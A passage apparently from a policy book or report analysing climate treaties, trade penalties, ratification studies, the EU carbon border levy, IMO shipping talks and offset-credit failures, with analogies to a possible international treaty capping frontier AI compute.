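benefit to itself of its own cut + trade loss it avoids > abatement cost

In the earlier example with states A, B, C and D, only A and B formed a stable treaty. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each lost trading partner lowers an outsider's payoff by 2.7. With A and B inside, C's payoff from staying out falls from 6 to 0.6, so it joins and gets 2.5. D would then lose three trading partners by staying out, which lowers its payoff from 9 to 0.9, so it joins and gets 1. The penalty grows with every new member, so persuading C makes it possible to persuade D, and once all four have joined, no state bears the penalty.

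The Montreal Protocol of 1987 bars members from trading ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) with countries outside the treaty. A country that made refrigerators with CFCs risked losing its suppliers and customers if it stayed out. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to meet their added costs. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if China and India joined, which both soon did. Every state has now ratified the protocol, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition within a few decades.

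The trade ban's contribution to this success is uncertain. Chemical companies found substitutes quickly, and rich countries had reason to act whatever others did, because banning CFCs protected their own people from skin cancer. India demanded money before signing, so the fund may have mattered as much as the threat of trade penalties. The treaty shows that penalties and payments can work together when cuts are cheap.

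In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Members would maintain a minimum carbon price and place a uniform penalty tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, no club was stable without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough for nearly every region to join. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff was not enough for every region to join.

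This follows from the cost triangle used to estimate Kyoto's burden. If the abatement cost curve is a straight line, quadrupling the carbon price quadruples the cuts and raises the total cost sixteenfold, while the loss a given tariff imposes on a non-member stays roughly the same. Trade penalties can therefore draw countries into a moderate treaty more easily than into a strict one. Tariffs also have the advantage that members may be willing to impose them, since a small tariff can benefit the importing country by lowering the price that foreign sellers receive.

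### The European border levy

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism is the closest existing thing to such a club, though it charges for the carbon in particular goods regardless of which treaties their country of origin has joined. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, explains that the EU created it to replace the free permits that had protected European factories from competitors with lower carbon costs.

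Suppose making a tonne of steel abroad releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU carbon price is €80 a tonne. Once the levy is fully phased in, the importer owes €160. If the exporting country already charges its steelmakers €30 a tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes only €100, and the exporting country's government collects the €60 that would otherwise go to the EU. The deduction rules expressly recognise Turkey's new emissions trading system (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Turkey sells much of its steel to Europe, so the levy gave it a reason to create the system, though it also had other reasons.

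The levy came fully into force in January 2026, but importers have not yet paid it because certificates for that year's imports go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). It has already affected trade. *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das) describes small Indian steel exporters facing weaker European demand and the expense of measuring their emissions.

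India and South Africa have repeatedly condemned the levy as unilateral, and the dispute intensified at the UN climate conference in Brazil in 2025. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) explains that many critics consider it unfair for poor countries to pay a price set in Europe. It adds that producers with cheap renewable power could gain an advantage in the European market. Even so, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on 1 December 2026 to strengthen the levy (Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026)).

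### The fight over shipping

Ships produce about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, and ports can readily enforce emissions rules through inspections. Under the main treaty on pollution from ships, a port can detain a substandard vessel whatever flag it flies, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in a country outside the treaty.

In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved a draft "net-zero framework" by 63 votes to 16. It would have tightened limits on emissions from ships' fuel between 2028 and 2035. Ships that exceeded the limits would have bought "remedial units", and the proceeds would have helped developing countries clean up their shipping.

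Before the October vote on formally adopting the IMO Net-Zero Framework, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. Governments voted 57 to 49 for Saudi Arabia's proposal to delay by a year. The framework emerged largely intact from further talks in September 2026, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers to weaken it (Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*).

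It failed in December, although most parties, including the EU, China, Brazil and the small island states, still supported it, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The IMO held no vote. Its secretary-general argued that forcing a decision would damage the unity needed to carry it out (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

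Governments instead approved the outline of a weaker text for negotiation in April 2027. The outline leaves the new limits blank. The framework would have made shipping companies pay into a fund, while the weaker text would let them invest in clean projects and perhaps profit from them. The first compliance period would begin in 2030. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that each year of delay lets owners order more ships that will burn fossil fuels for decades.

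### Retaliation and Barrett's answer

A country that faces a trade penalty can retaliate, which may leave both sides poorer without cutting emissions. Other countries retaliated when the EU began charging foreign airlines for emissions in 2012. China held up orders for European aircraft, and the US Congress authorised the government to bar American airlines from paying. The EU suspended the charge on flights to and from other continents before the end of the year.

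Barrett, whose models predicted small climate treaties, accepts that unilateral measures such as the EU levy "may only invite retaliation". In a Project Syndicate article written with other economists after the 2023 climate conference, he proposes putting the trade penalty in a treaty whose members must meet the same standard they impose on outsiders. They suggest starting with single industries, such as aluminium. Aluminium smelters produce about 2 per cent of global emissions and could avoid much of that by replacing the carbon rods they use. Members of an aluminium treaty would make this change and import the metal only from one another. Richer members would help poorer ones with the cost.

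A country outside an agreement has less reason to complain when members accept the rule themselves and invite it to join on the same terms. Barrett and his co-authors point to the Kigali Amendment, which restricts trade with non-members and still won bipartisan approval in the US Senate in 2022. The amendment also meets part of the Senate's earlier objection to Kyoto, because it sets binding limits for developing countries, though on later dates.

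The shipping dispute shows a weakness in this answer. The framework came from a multilateral body, applied to ships under every flag and had majority support, yet the United States still threatened its supporters. Fair procedure may make retaliation harder to justify, but countries can still retaliate. Barrett's aluminium treaty would avoid one difficulty the IMO faced, because willing countries could begin without the unwilling ones, but they would need to buy enough of the world's aluminium for exclusion from their market to hurt.

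### Exit clauses and the denial of chips

A Paris-style agreement on AI, in which each government set its own limit, would be easy to join and would probably not need US Senate approval, but it would restrain AI development less. Half of a promised emissions cut brings roughly half the benefit, whereas if one leading AI country pledges to halt and another pledges almost nothing, the second can still build the system that both governments fear.

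Negotiators of a binding limit would have to decide how a member may leave. In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that NATO's members and China accept a compute cap while a weaker state stays outside. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. While the cap was in force, any party could withdraw by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice.

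Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast a data centre can be built. Suppose an outsider obtains enough chips to train a system at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice on the first day would be free to respond when the outsider was ready. Finke notes that faster construction would change the figure, and that reliable monitoring of chips might make such a short period unnecessary.

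| Agreement | Notice required | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | six months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | three months | none |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | one year | Canada, 2012 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | one year, after an initial three | United States, 2020 and 2026 |
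| Scher and colleagues' AI draft | one year, with surrender of chips | – |
| Finke's AI proposal | four months | – |

A short notice period helps protect members against an outsider, but it also makes it easier for one member to endanger the others. A country with working data centres could prepare during the four-month notice period and start a forbidden training run the day its withdrawal took effect. An extra year of emissions from a departing member changes the climate very little, but one large training run might be the event the agreement was meant to prevent. Members also decide for themselves which events are extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that it could build defences the treaty banned. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI.

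An AI agreement could also forbid members to give notice of withdrawal in its first years, as the Paris Agreement did for three years. That rule kept the United States in for almost the whole of Trump's first term, and voters then chose a president who reversed the decision to leave. Finke's proposal has no such period. With one, however, a government that feared being trapped might refuse to sign.

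Finke assumes that members could not switch off each other's AI systems, and that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Scher and colleagues would add a material penalty by denying chips to countries outside the agreement. This resembles the Montreal trade ban more than Nordhaus's tariff, because the withheld goods are the ones a country needs to break the rule. Denying an outsider chips would slow its AI projects even if it did not change the government's mind.

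Refusing to sell chips would work slowly against a country that already had many. If methods kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, an outsider that bought no new chips could do after two years what had once required nine times as many chips. The penalty's effect also depends on who imposes it. If the United States and China both refuse to sell, most countries have nowhere else to buy chips, but if either stays out of the agreement, it can supply the other outsiders.

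China has shown that it can retaliate. In October 2025, shortly after the United States widened its export restrictions to cover more Chinese companies, China announced tighter controls on rare earths, metals that makers of chips and many other products need. Within weeks, the two governments suspended both measures for a year. The risk of such retaliation would be small if both countries imposed a chip embargo on a small outsider, but large if the embargo targeted one of them after it had left the agreement.

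## What statistical studies of ratification found

Canada, Russia and the United States each had several possible reasons for their decisions on Kyoto, and no single case shows which reason mattered most. Since 2000, economists and political scientists have compared when up to 175 countries ratified the climate treaties. If cost decides participation, the states that had to cut emissions the most should have ratified last or not at all. McLean and Stone looked for this pattern and did not find it, though their measure of cost has serious weaknesses.

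### How survival analysis works

Most of these studies use survival analysis, a method that medical statisticians developed to study how long patients live. Here it is used to study how long countries take to ratify. The hazard of ratifying is the probability that a country that has not yet ratified will do so in the next period. If 100 countries are outside a treaty in January and 10 of them ratify during the year, the hazard for that year is 10 per cent.

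Nearly every state eventually ratified Kyoto and Paris, so comparing members with non-members would reveal little. Survival analysis instead compares how long states took to ratify. It treats a country that has not ratified by the end of the study as one that may still do so.

The usual model starts from a baseline hazard that all countries share and adjusts it for each country's characteristics:

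hazard of country *i* in year *t* = baseline in year *t* × exp(*β₁* × cost + *β₂* × income + *β₃* × democracy + *β₄* × partners' ratification)

Researchers usually report a hazard ratio, exp(*β*), for each characteristic. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 2 means that a one-unit increase in the characteristic doubles the hazard. At a steady hazard of 10 per cent a year, half of a group of countries would ratify within about six and a half years, compared with about three years at 20 per cent.

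Cost is the hardest characteristic to measure, and most studies use a substitute such as total emissions, fuel exports or whether a country has a target. They measure democracy with an index of political and civil rights, and ties to other states by counting how many of a country's partners have ratified, giving more weight to the important ones. A country that sells 60 per cent of its exports to the EU and 40 per cent to the United States would score 0 on Kyoto before the EU ratified in 2002 and 60 afterwards.

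### From the 1992 Convention to Kyoto

Fredriksson and Gaston (2000) found in *Ratification of the 1992 Climate Change Convention* that countries with high total emissions ratified the Convention sooner than others, as did countries with civil liberties. They attribute the first result to political pressure on large polluters. This result does not contradict the view that high abatement costs discourage ratification, because the Convention set no binding limits and a large emitter could satisfy its critics at little expense.

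Von Stein (2008), in *The International Law and Politics of Climate Change*, argued that binding commitments may deter the states whose behaviour is furthest from what a treaty requires, while looser commitments attract many members but change little. The ratification records of the UN Framework Convention and the more demanding Kyoto Protocol supported this argument. Von Stein also examined two provisions that gave countries more flexibility in meeting their commitments. The results for one were consistent with the idea that flexibility makes states less reluctant to join, but the results for the other tended to point the opposite way.

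Yamagata, Yang and Galaskiewicz (2012), in *A contingency theory of policy innovation*, compared ratification of the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol across 166 countries from 1992 to 2008. Domestic politics, economic conditions and the behaviour of similar or closely connected countries explained ratification of Kyoto better than ratification of the Convention. Exposure to what they call world society, such as scientific bodies and international environmental groups, was important for the Convention. National interests therefore seem to matter more when a treaty imposes obligations.

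Studies disagree about which lobbies affected ratification of Kyoto. Fredriksson, Neumayer and Ujhelyi (2007), in *Kyoto protocol cooperation*, studied 170 countries and found that environmental lobbying made ratification more likely, especially where governments were more corrupt. They had expected this because a corruptible government may respond more readily to any organised lobby. According to the review of earlier work in *Legal Traditions and the Ratification of the Paris Agreement* (Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid, 2024), the 2007 study found no sign that industry lobbying slowed ratification, whereas von Stein found that industry lobbying had an effect on Kyoto ratification and environmental lobbying had none. Studies of this kind often measure lobbying by the number of environmental groups in a country or the size of its industry, which indicates how much pressure lobbies could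 apply but not what they did.

Zahran, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Ecological Development and Global Climate Change*, used survival analysis and a simpler yes-or-no model of ratification. They found that countries' economic, political and cultural development explained much of the variation in Kyoto ratification. But richer and more democratic countries also differed in their costs and their ties to the EU, so this finding does not isolate the effect of cost.

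### Following trade partners

*Exploring the Nature of Strategic Interactions in the Ratification Process* (Sauquet, 2011) examines whether states respond to one another's ratifications of the Kyoto Protocol. The data cover 164 countries from 1998 to 2009, and 84 per cent of them ratified. The median country took five years, and 54 ratified in 2002.

Countries became more likely to ratify after their main export markets had done so. Developing countries also followed the rich countries that paid for offset projects there. Geographical neighbours had no detectable influence. As a check, Sauquet linked countries by alphabetical position, pairing the first with the last, and found no effect, as expected. Democracies ratified sooner, and countries that depended on fuel exports tended to ratify later.

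Sauquet also found that a country became less likely to ratify as the total number of ratifications rose, and interpreted this as free riding. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the total is almost the same for every country in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from the passage of time. The countries still outside after several years may also have been the most reluctant from the start.

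Part of the association between offset projects and ratification is built into the measure. Sauquet measured each country's ties to funders by the projects it had registered by the end of the period, but only countries that had ratified could host projects, so a country that never ratified had no such ties. The trade result does not have this flaw, and it agrees with Rowan's finding on trading partners and Paris pledges.

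### Emission quotas and the pull of the EU

McLean and Stone tried to measure how far each country would have to change by subtracting a forecast of its carbon dioxide emissions from the amount its Kyoto target allowed. Canada's limit, for example, was 403 million tonnes, or 94 per cent of the 429 million it emitted in 1990. The forecasts came from a statistical model based on national income, growth, population, land area and whether the country had been communist. Countries with a negative result had to cut emissions, while those with a positive result would have allowances to sell. Countries without targets scored zero.

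They then analysed ratifications from 1997 to 2003, first for all countries in their data and then for the 35 or so with targets. The table gives the hazard ratios for some of the characteristics they tested.

| Characteristic | All countries | Countries with targets |
|---|---|---|
| More generous quota | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |
| EU member | 2.8 | 36 |
| EU candidate approved for talks in 1997 | 2.9 | 22 |
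| EU candidate approved for talks in 1999 | 2.5 | 22 |
| OPEC member | almost 0 | – |
| Parliamentary government | no detectable effect | 8.3 |
| Government further right (per point on a seven-point scale) | no detectable effect | 0.27 |

McLean and Stone found that the strictness of a country's emissions target did not predict when it ratified, whether they used the original targets or those adjusted for forests at Marrakesh in 2001. National income and population had no detectable effect either. Countries with targets were not clearly slower to ratify than countries without them, although only those with targets had to cut emissions.

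Among countries with targets, the EU made the largest difference to ratification. McLean and Stone argue that European governments set aside domestic disputes and acted together to gain influence abroad. Candidates for EU membership had another reason to ratify, because the EU required them to join every environmental treaty it was party to.

Poland is an example. It depended on coal, and one set of EU rules on large power stations alone would cost it an estimated €3.5 billion. Its environment minister said that ratifying Kyoto could bring essential political benefits for European integration, and Poland ratified in December 2002. It had hoped to sell its surplus allowances, but the European Commission made it cut the emission allowances it planned to issue for 2005 to 2007 by 16.5 per cent, or 141 million tonnes.

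No OPEC member ratified during the period of the study. Nigeria ratified in December 2004 and Qatar in January 2005, after Russia's ratification ensured that the treaty would take effect. Most of the others followed in 2005. OPEC members had no targets and stood to lose only from other countries' cuts, a loss that the quota measure does not capture. Their delay therefore supports a cost explanation if cost includes lost exports.

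### How much the result counts against cost

McLean and Stone's finding is the strongest statistical evidence against the idea that states simply ratify when compliance is cheap. It does not rule out an effect of cost, because they measure the size of a cut in tonnes and not the burden it places on a country. A cut of 100 million tonnes was about 2 per cent of American emissions in 1990 but nearly a quarter of Canada's.

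The United States faced the largest cut and stayed out, which is consistent with high costs deterring ratification. Russia had the largest surplus but was still outside in 2003 because it was holding out for trade concessions. McLean and Stone report that such outliers did not unduly influence their results. Even so, Russia's delay shows that a state may ratify late because it is bargaining rather than because it finds the treaty expensive.

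The EU result also partly reflects cost. EU members expected to need much smaller cuts below their forecast emissions than the United States and Canada did. Emissions in the formerly communist candidate countries had collapsed, and Poland's target let it emit 15.5 per cent more than in 1990. McLean and Stone included quotas and EU ties in the same model, but about 25 of the countries with targets were EU members or candidates, which left only about ten others for comparison.

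The estimates are imprecise. The published statistics imply that the true hazard ratio for EU members could be anywhere from about 3 to 400. The 15 members also ratified together, so their ratifications resemble one decision more than fifteen. Still, they included both Denmark, which had accepted a deep cut, and Portugal, which was allowed to increase its emissions, so political ties could evidently override the differences in cost within the EU. No EU member or candidate had a burden like the American one, so it is unknown whether political ties could have overridden that as well.

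### Legal tradition and the Paris Agreement

Each state chose its own pledge under the Paris Agreement, so the treaty itself imposed almost no differences in cost. Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid counted the days each of 175 countries took to ratify after the agreement opened for signature on 22 April 2016. By the end of 2021, 173 had done so.

One study compared common law countries, which follow the English tradition of treating judges' decisions as a major source of law, with civil law countries, whose law rests mainly on written codes. One theory predicts that civil law countries will ratify environmental treaties sooner because they are more willing to regulate. Another predicts that common law countries will prefer an agreement like Paris, whose pledges are not binding, because it is less likely to conflict with their own law. The results matched the second prediction. At any given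 time, a common law country that had not yet ratified was 71 per cent more likely to do so than a comparable civil law country.

The result held after controlling for colonial history, culture and the quality of institutions. However, eight of the nine countries in the data that ratified on the first day had common law, and almost all were small islands, among them Barbados, Fiji and the Maldives. Without these nine countries, the difference fell to about 49 per cent. The model includes an index of vulnerability to climate change, but it may not fully capture the fear of losing territory to the sea.

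Dependence on fossil fuels slowed ratification of the Paris Agreement even though the agreement imposed no emissions cuts. A country that earned 10 percentage points more of its national income from fossil fuels than an otherwise similar country had about a 40 per cent lower hazard of ratifying. A larger manufacturing sector was also associated with slower ratification, though the evidence was weaker, and income per person had no clear effect. Legal tradition had no significant association with how ambitious a country's pledge was, so it may affect how quickly governments ratify without affecting how much they pledge.

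### Treaty members without obligations

Most of Kyoto's parties had no limits on their emissions, so in a sample of 160 or 170 countries, most ratifications cost the government almost nothing. Findings from such samples are mainly about which countries readily join treaties, not which will accept a burden.

Sauquet tried to address this by letting the baseline hazard differ between countries with and without targets, and the results barely changed. But that method still assumes that democracy or trade has the same effect in both groups. McLean and Stone's separate analysis suggests that this assumption can mislead, because parliamentary government and the ruling party's politics had no detectable effect in the full set of countries but large effects among those with targets.

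Ratification dates also don't show whether a treaty changed anyone's emissions. Countries that expected their emissions to fall anyway had more reason to accept a target, so Kyoto may have contributed little to their later cuts.

### Kyoto's effect on emissions and imported carbon

Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, tried to remove this bias with data on 40 countries that produce more than 80 per cent of the world's emissions. They needed an instrument, meaning a variable that made countries more likely to accept a Kyoto target but had no other connection with their emissions. They chose membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. States that accept one international institution may be more willing to accept another, but joining the court has no direct effect on emissions.

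Membership of the International Criminal Court raised the estimated probability of a Kyoto commitment by 44 percentage points. Aichele and Felbermayr also used two other instruments: other countries' membership of the court, with large and nearby countries given more weight, and a country's own past population growth. They compared average emissions in 1997–2000, before most countries ratified, with those in 2004–2007.

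They also calculated each country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions caused by what its residents consume:

carbon footprint = domestic emissions + emissions from making imports − emissions from making exports

| Change in countries with commitments, relative to others | Simple comparison | Estimate with instruments and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic emissions per person | −16% | −7% |
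| Carbon footprint per person | −8% | +6%, not statistically different from zero |
| Net carbon imports as a share of domestic emissions | +9 points | +14 points |

Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes and its imports and exports contain equal amounts of carbon. On these estimates, Kyoto would reduce the country's domestic emissions to 93 tonnes, but the country would also import a net 13 tonnes, for a footprint of 106. Aichele and Felbermayr conclude that the treaty had at best no effect on world emissions, because production moved to countries without limits. Senator Hagel had predicted this leakage in 1997.

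Most of the drop from 16 to 7 per cent came from adjusting for differences in economic growth. With that adjustment and no instruments, the estimate was about 8 per cent. If the instruments are valid, the bias they were meant to correct therefore seems to have been small.

The instruments are open to doubt. Court membership alone was too weakly related to Kyoto commitments to give reliable estimates. The estimates therefore depend on past population growth as well, which may affect later emissions in other ways, such as through the population's age. EU countries also tended to join both the court and Kyoto, so some of the effect attributed to Kyoto may come from other European policies.

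China's export boom is another possible explanation for the rise in imported carbon. Aichele and Felbermayr left China out as a check and still found an increase of 13 points. But they dropped it only from the set of countries they compared, and still counted Chinese goods in other countries' footprints. If those goods went disproportionately to Europe for reasons unrelated to climate policy, the increase would look like an effect of Kyoto.

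The fall in domestic emissions also disappeared when the sample excluded the formerly communist countries. The increase in imported carbon was more consistent across the study's tests. The data end in 2007, a year before the Kyoto limits began to apply, so the study measures only how countries prepared for the limits.

### Applying the estimates to AI

In these studies, cost best predicts reluctance to ratify when a country's income depends on what the treaty would restrict, as it does for the oil exporters. Cost is a much weaker predictor of the order in which states with moderate costs ratify, which EU ties and domestic institutions predicted better. None of the studies can show how large a burden a state will accept, because few states faced a large one, and those that did also had other reasons for their decisions.

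The problem would be worse for an AI treaty. Suppose 190 states could join a pause, and a model predicted that all of them would. If only the United States and China refused, the model would be right about 99 per cent of the states and wrong about the two whose participation the agreement needs. More data on the other 188 would not help, because most of them would give up little at first. For Kyoto, researchers could compare about ten countries that had targets and were outside the EU's orbit. For AI they would have only two, which differ in political system, alliances and technological position as well as in how much a pause would cost them.

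The findings on ties between states may apply better to countries that would follow the United States and China into a pause than to those two themselves. A state that depends on American or Chinese trade might wait for its partner to join, and might then join quickly if joining gave it access to chips, as EU candidates ratified Kyoto to gain entry to the EU. The EU could demand ratification because only it could grant the membership the candidates wanted, and neither the United States nor China has that kind of leverage over the other.

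## Emissions trading, offset credits and tradable compute quotas

Governments at Kyoto also tried to make unequal costs matter less by letting a country with expensive cuts pay for cheaper ones elsewhere. The cost of joining then depended on both the price of an allowance and the state of the country's own power stations. Since January 2026, researchers have proposed similar markets for the computation that AI companies use.

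### How trade lowers unequal costs

Suppose two countries must cut 100 units of emissions between them. The marginal cost of the *q*th unit is 2*q* in the high-cost country and 0.5*q* in the low-cost one. If each country cuts 50 units, the last one costs 100 in the high-cost country and 25 in the low-cost one. Both gain if the high-cost country pays the low-cost one a price between 25 and 100 to make an extra cut on its behalf. They stop trading when the last unit costs 40 in both countries.

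| | High-cost country | Low-cost country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts under an equal split | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Cost under an equal split | 2,500 | 625 | 3,125 |
| Cuts with trade | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Cost of those cuts | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Payment for 30 units at a price of 40 | pays 1,200 | receives 1,200 | 0 |
| Net cost with trade | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Saving | 900 | 225 | 1,125 |

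Emissions fall by 100 units either way. The method suits greenhouse gases because, as UNFCCC's *The mechanisms under the Kyoto Protocol* (2006) puts it, the atmosphere benefits equally wherever the cut takes place.

The way negotiators divide the required cuts changes who pays but not where the cuts happen. Suppose the high-cost country must deliver all 100 units and the low-cost country has no limit. The high-cost country still cuts 20 units and the low-cost country 80, at a price of 40 per unit. The high-cost country now buys 80 units for 3,200 and spends a total of 3,600, compared with 10,000 if it made all the cuts itself. The low-cost country makes a profit of 1,600. Negotiators can therefore offer a country a looser target as a side payment, as they did with Russia's surplus.

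A country that profits from selling cuts has a reason to join the treaty, but also to refuse a limit on its own emissions. In the same example, if the low-cost country later accepts a duty to cut 50 units, its profit of 1,600 becomes a cost of 400.

### Kyoto's three instruments

| Instrument | What the buyer gets | Seller | Attraction for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions trading | an unused allowance | a country with a target | income from staying under its limit |
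| Joint Implementation | a credit from a project, for which the host country gives up one allowance | a country with a target, often a formerly communist one | foreign money for modernising industry |
| Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) | a credit from a project | a developing country without a target | income without any limit on emissions |

Only members could use these markets. An industrialised country had to ratify the protocol, calculate its allowances, keep a registry of trades and report its emissions every year, according to the UNFCCC's *Mechanisms under the Kyoto Protocol*. Companies could trade under their governments' authority.

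Emissions trading appealed to countries that expected to buy, especially the United States, but it did not win over the Senate. The markets provided a cheap way to comply for the countries that stayed in, including the nine that exceeded their limits in the first period.

Joint Implementation gave countries such as Ukraine and Poland a way to earn money by cutting emissions from old factories and leaking pipelines. The CDM did the same for countries without targets. It began as a Brazilian proposal for a fund financed by penalties on rich countries that missed their targets, and became a market during the Kyoto talks. *Overview of the Kyoto Mechanisms* (Haites and Yamin, 2004) noted that the CDM was the first of the three Kyoto mechanisms to work in practice, and at that time still the only one.

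A developing country had to ratify before it could host CDM projects, so the prospect of income gave it a reason to join. China became the largest seller of credits without accepting any limit. In the example above, a seller with no limit would give up 2,000 by taking on half the duty. The CDM therefore gave developing countries another reason to refuse targets.

### Credits for cuts that would have happened anyway

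A project's cut is "additional" if it would not have happened without the income from credits. The buyer of a credit emits one more tonne, so a credit from a project that was going ahead anyway raises world emissions by a tonne. If 60 of the 80 units sold by the low-cost country would have been cut without the sale, the treaty reduces emissions by 40 units instead of 100, even though both countries comply with it.

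Buyers in most markets complain about worthless goods, but a company can still use a worthless offset credit to meet its legal duty, so neither buyer nor seller has a financial reason to expose the fault.

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, studied over 1,000 wind farms in India. They identified farms supported by the Clean Development Mechanism that were at least as attractive to investors as farms built without it. These supported farms would very likely have been built anyway, since investors had funded no more attractive ones without credits. At least 52 per cent of the approved credits went to such farms. The true share could be higher, because the method identifies only the clearest cases.

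The LSE, which employed some of the researchers, calculated that at this rate the CDM may have added 6.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. That figure is much less reliable, because it depends on Indian wind farms being typical of the whole programme and would require almost 12 billion credits, about seven times as many as the CDM had issued by early 2015.

Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025) found in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* that Chinese manufacturers selling Clean Development Mechanism credits increased their emissions by 49 per cent after starting a project, compared with similar firms that had not applied. They attribute 35 percentage points of this to selection, since firms that were about to expand were more likely to propose projects. The projects themselves caused the other 14 points, because a factory that uses less energy per tonne of steel can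 sell its steel more cheaply and then makes more of it. Buyers also emitted more, using credits for cuts that did not occur. Chen and colleagues estimate that the resulting damage was four times as large as the gains from trade.

### Waste gas made for the credits

The most notorious credits came from HFC-23, a waste gas from the manufacture of a refrigerant. Under Kyoto's accounting, destroying one tonne of HFC-23 counted as cutting 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €10 a credit, a factory earned €117,000 for each tonne it burned and spent a small fraction of that. No factory would have burned the gas without a regulation or a payment, so these projects were additional in the ordinary sense. But the payment was so large that factories could profit by producing more of the gas in order to destroy it.

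The CDM had safeguards to stop plants from producing extra HFC-23 to earn credits for destroying it. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, compared periods when plants could and could not claim credits, and found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not. *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment* calls this compelling evidence that the safeguards had failed. It is less clear whether the projects raised total emissions, because the CDM's cautious rules also denied credit for some real destruction, perhaps nearly enough to cancel out the excess credits.

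Russia provides a cleaner test because its rules changed. Projects in Russia and elsewhere earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or SF6, another powerful industrial greenhouse gas. Two of these projects at first calculated their emission cuts cautiously, but lost their safeguards in 2011. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, found that all the Russian projects increased their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits by producing more of it.

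The EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, proposed banning HFC credits from the European market starting in January 2013, according to Inter Press Service's *Business Lobby Resists Ban on ‘Perverse’ Emissions* (2011). The EU adopted the ban despite opposition from companies that profited from the trade.

### Joint Implementation and surplus allowances

In theory, Joint Implementation protected against false credits better than the CDM did. The host country cancelled one allowance for every credit it issued, so if a credit was false, the host had to make up the difference by cutting emissions elsewhere at home. This protection failed when the host had allowances to spare, as Russia and Ukraine did.

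Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) examined the programme in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, a study for the Austrian, Finnish and Swiss governments. Host countries had issued almost 872 million credits by March 2015, each for one tonne. The researchers drew a random sample of 60 projects and checked whether their timelines and finances fitted the claim that they needed the credits. The claim was not plausible for projects with 73 per cent of the sample's credits, and it was questionable for projects with another 12 per cent.

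The largest group of credits, about a quarter of the total, came from Ukrainian projects to stop heaps of coal waste from catching fire. Most removed the remaining coal from the heaps. Their combined paperwork implied that they had produced about 30 per cent of all the coal in Ukraine. Almost all the projects had registered in 2012, at least four years after they began, so the prospect of credits almost certainly did not prompt the work. In Russia, most of the projects that captured gas at oil fields had started work six to nine years before an auditor looked at them.

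Ukraine published its project documents, so secrecy was not the main problem there. Host countries could approve projects under their own rules without international review, and 97 per cent of credits came from projects approved this way. Each project's owner chose and paid the auditor. One firm audited projects that generated 78 per cent of all credits. Of the sampled projects it had approved, 77 per cent made implausible claims, compared with 12 per cent of those approved by its competitors.

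Kollmuss and colleagues rated only one of the six main project types highly, the removal of nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, most of which were in the EU. Apart from the credits, the plants gained nothing from removing the gas, and in most of Western Europe their cuts were measured against a strict standard. About 97 per cent of Germany's credits came from projects that were probably sound, while more than 80 per cent of Russia's and Ukraine's credits raised serious doubts.

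About three-quarters of the 872 million credits were doubtful, and about 95 per cent came from countries with large surpluses. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 620 million tonnes. This is close to the estimate by Kollmuss and colleagues that the programme may have raised world emissions by 600 million tonnes. Their estimate depends on their own judgement of incomplete records. It also assumes that the buyers would otherwise have cut emissions at home. If they had bought surplus allowances directly, emissions would have been just as high.

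European companies could not use Russian or Ukrainian allowances in the EU's market, but they could use Joint Implementation credits, and had used more than 560 million of them by April 2015. The programme thus turned surplus allowances into credits that European factories could buy, and may have weakened the EU's cap by about 400 million tonnes.

### The European market and Article 6

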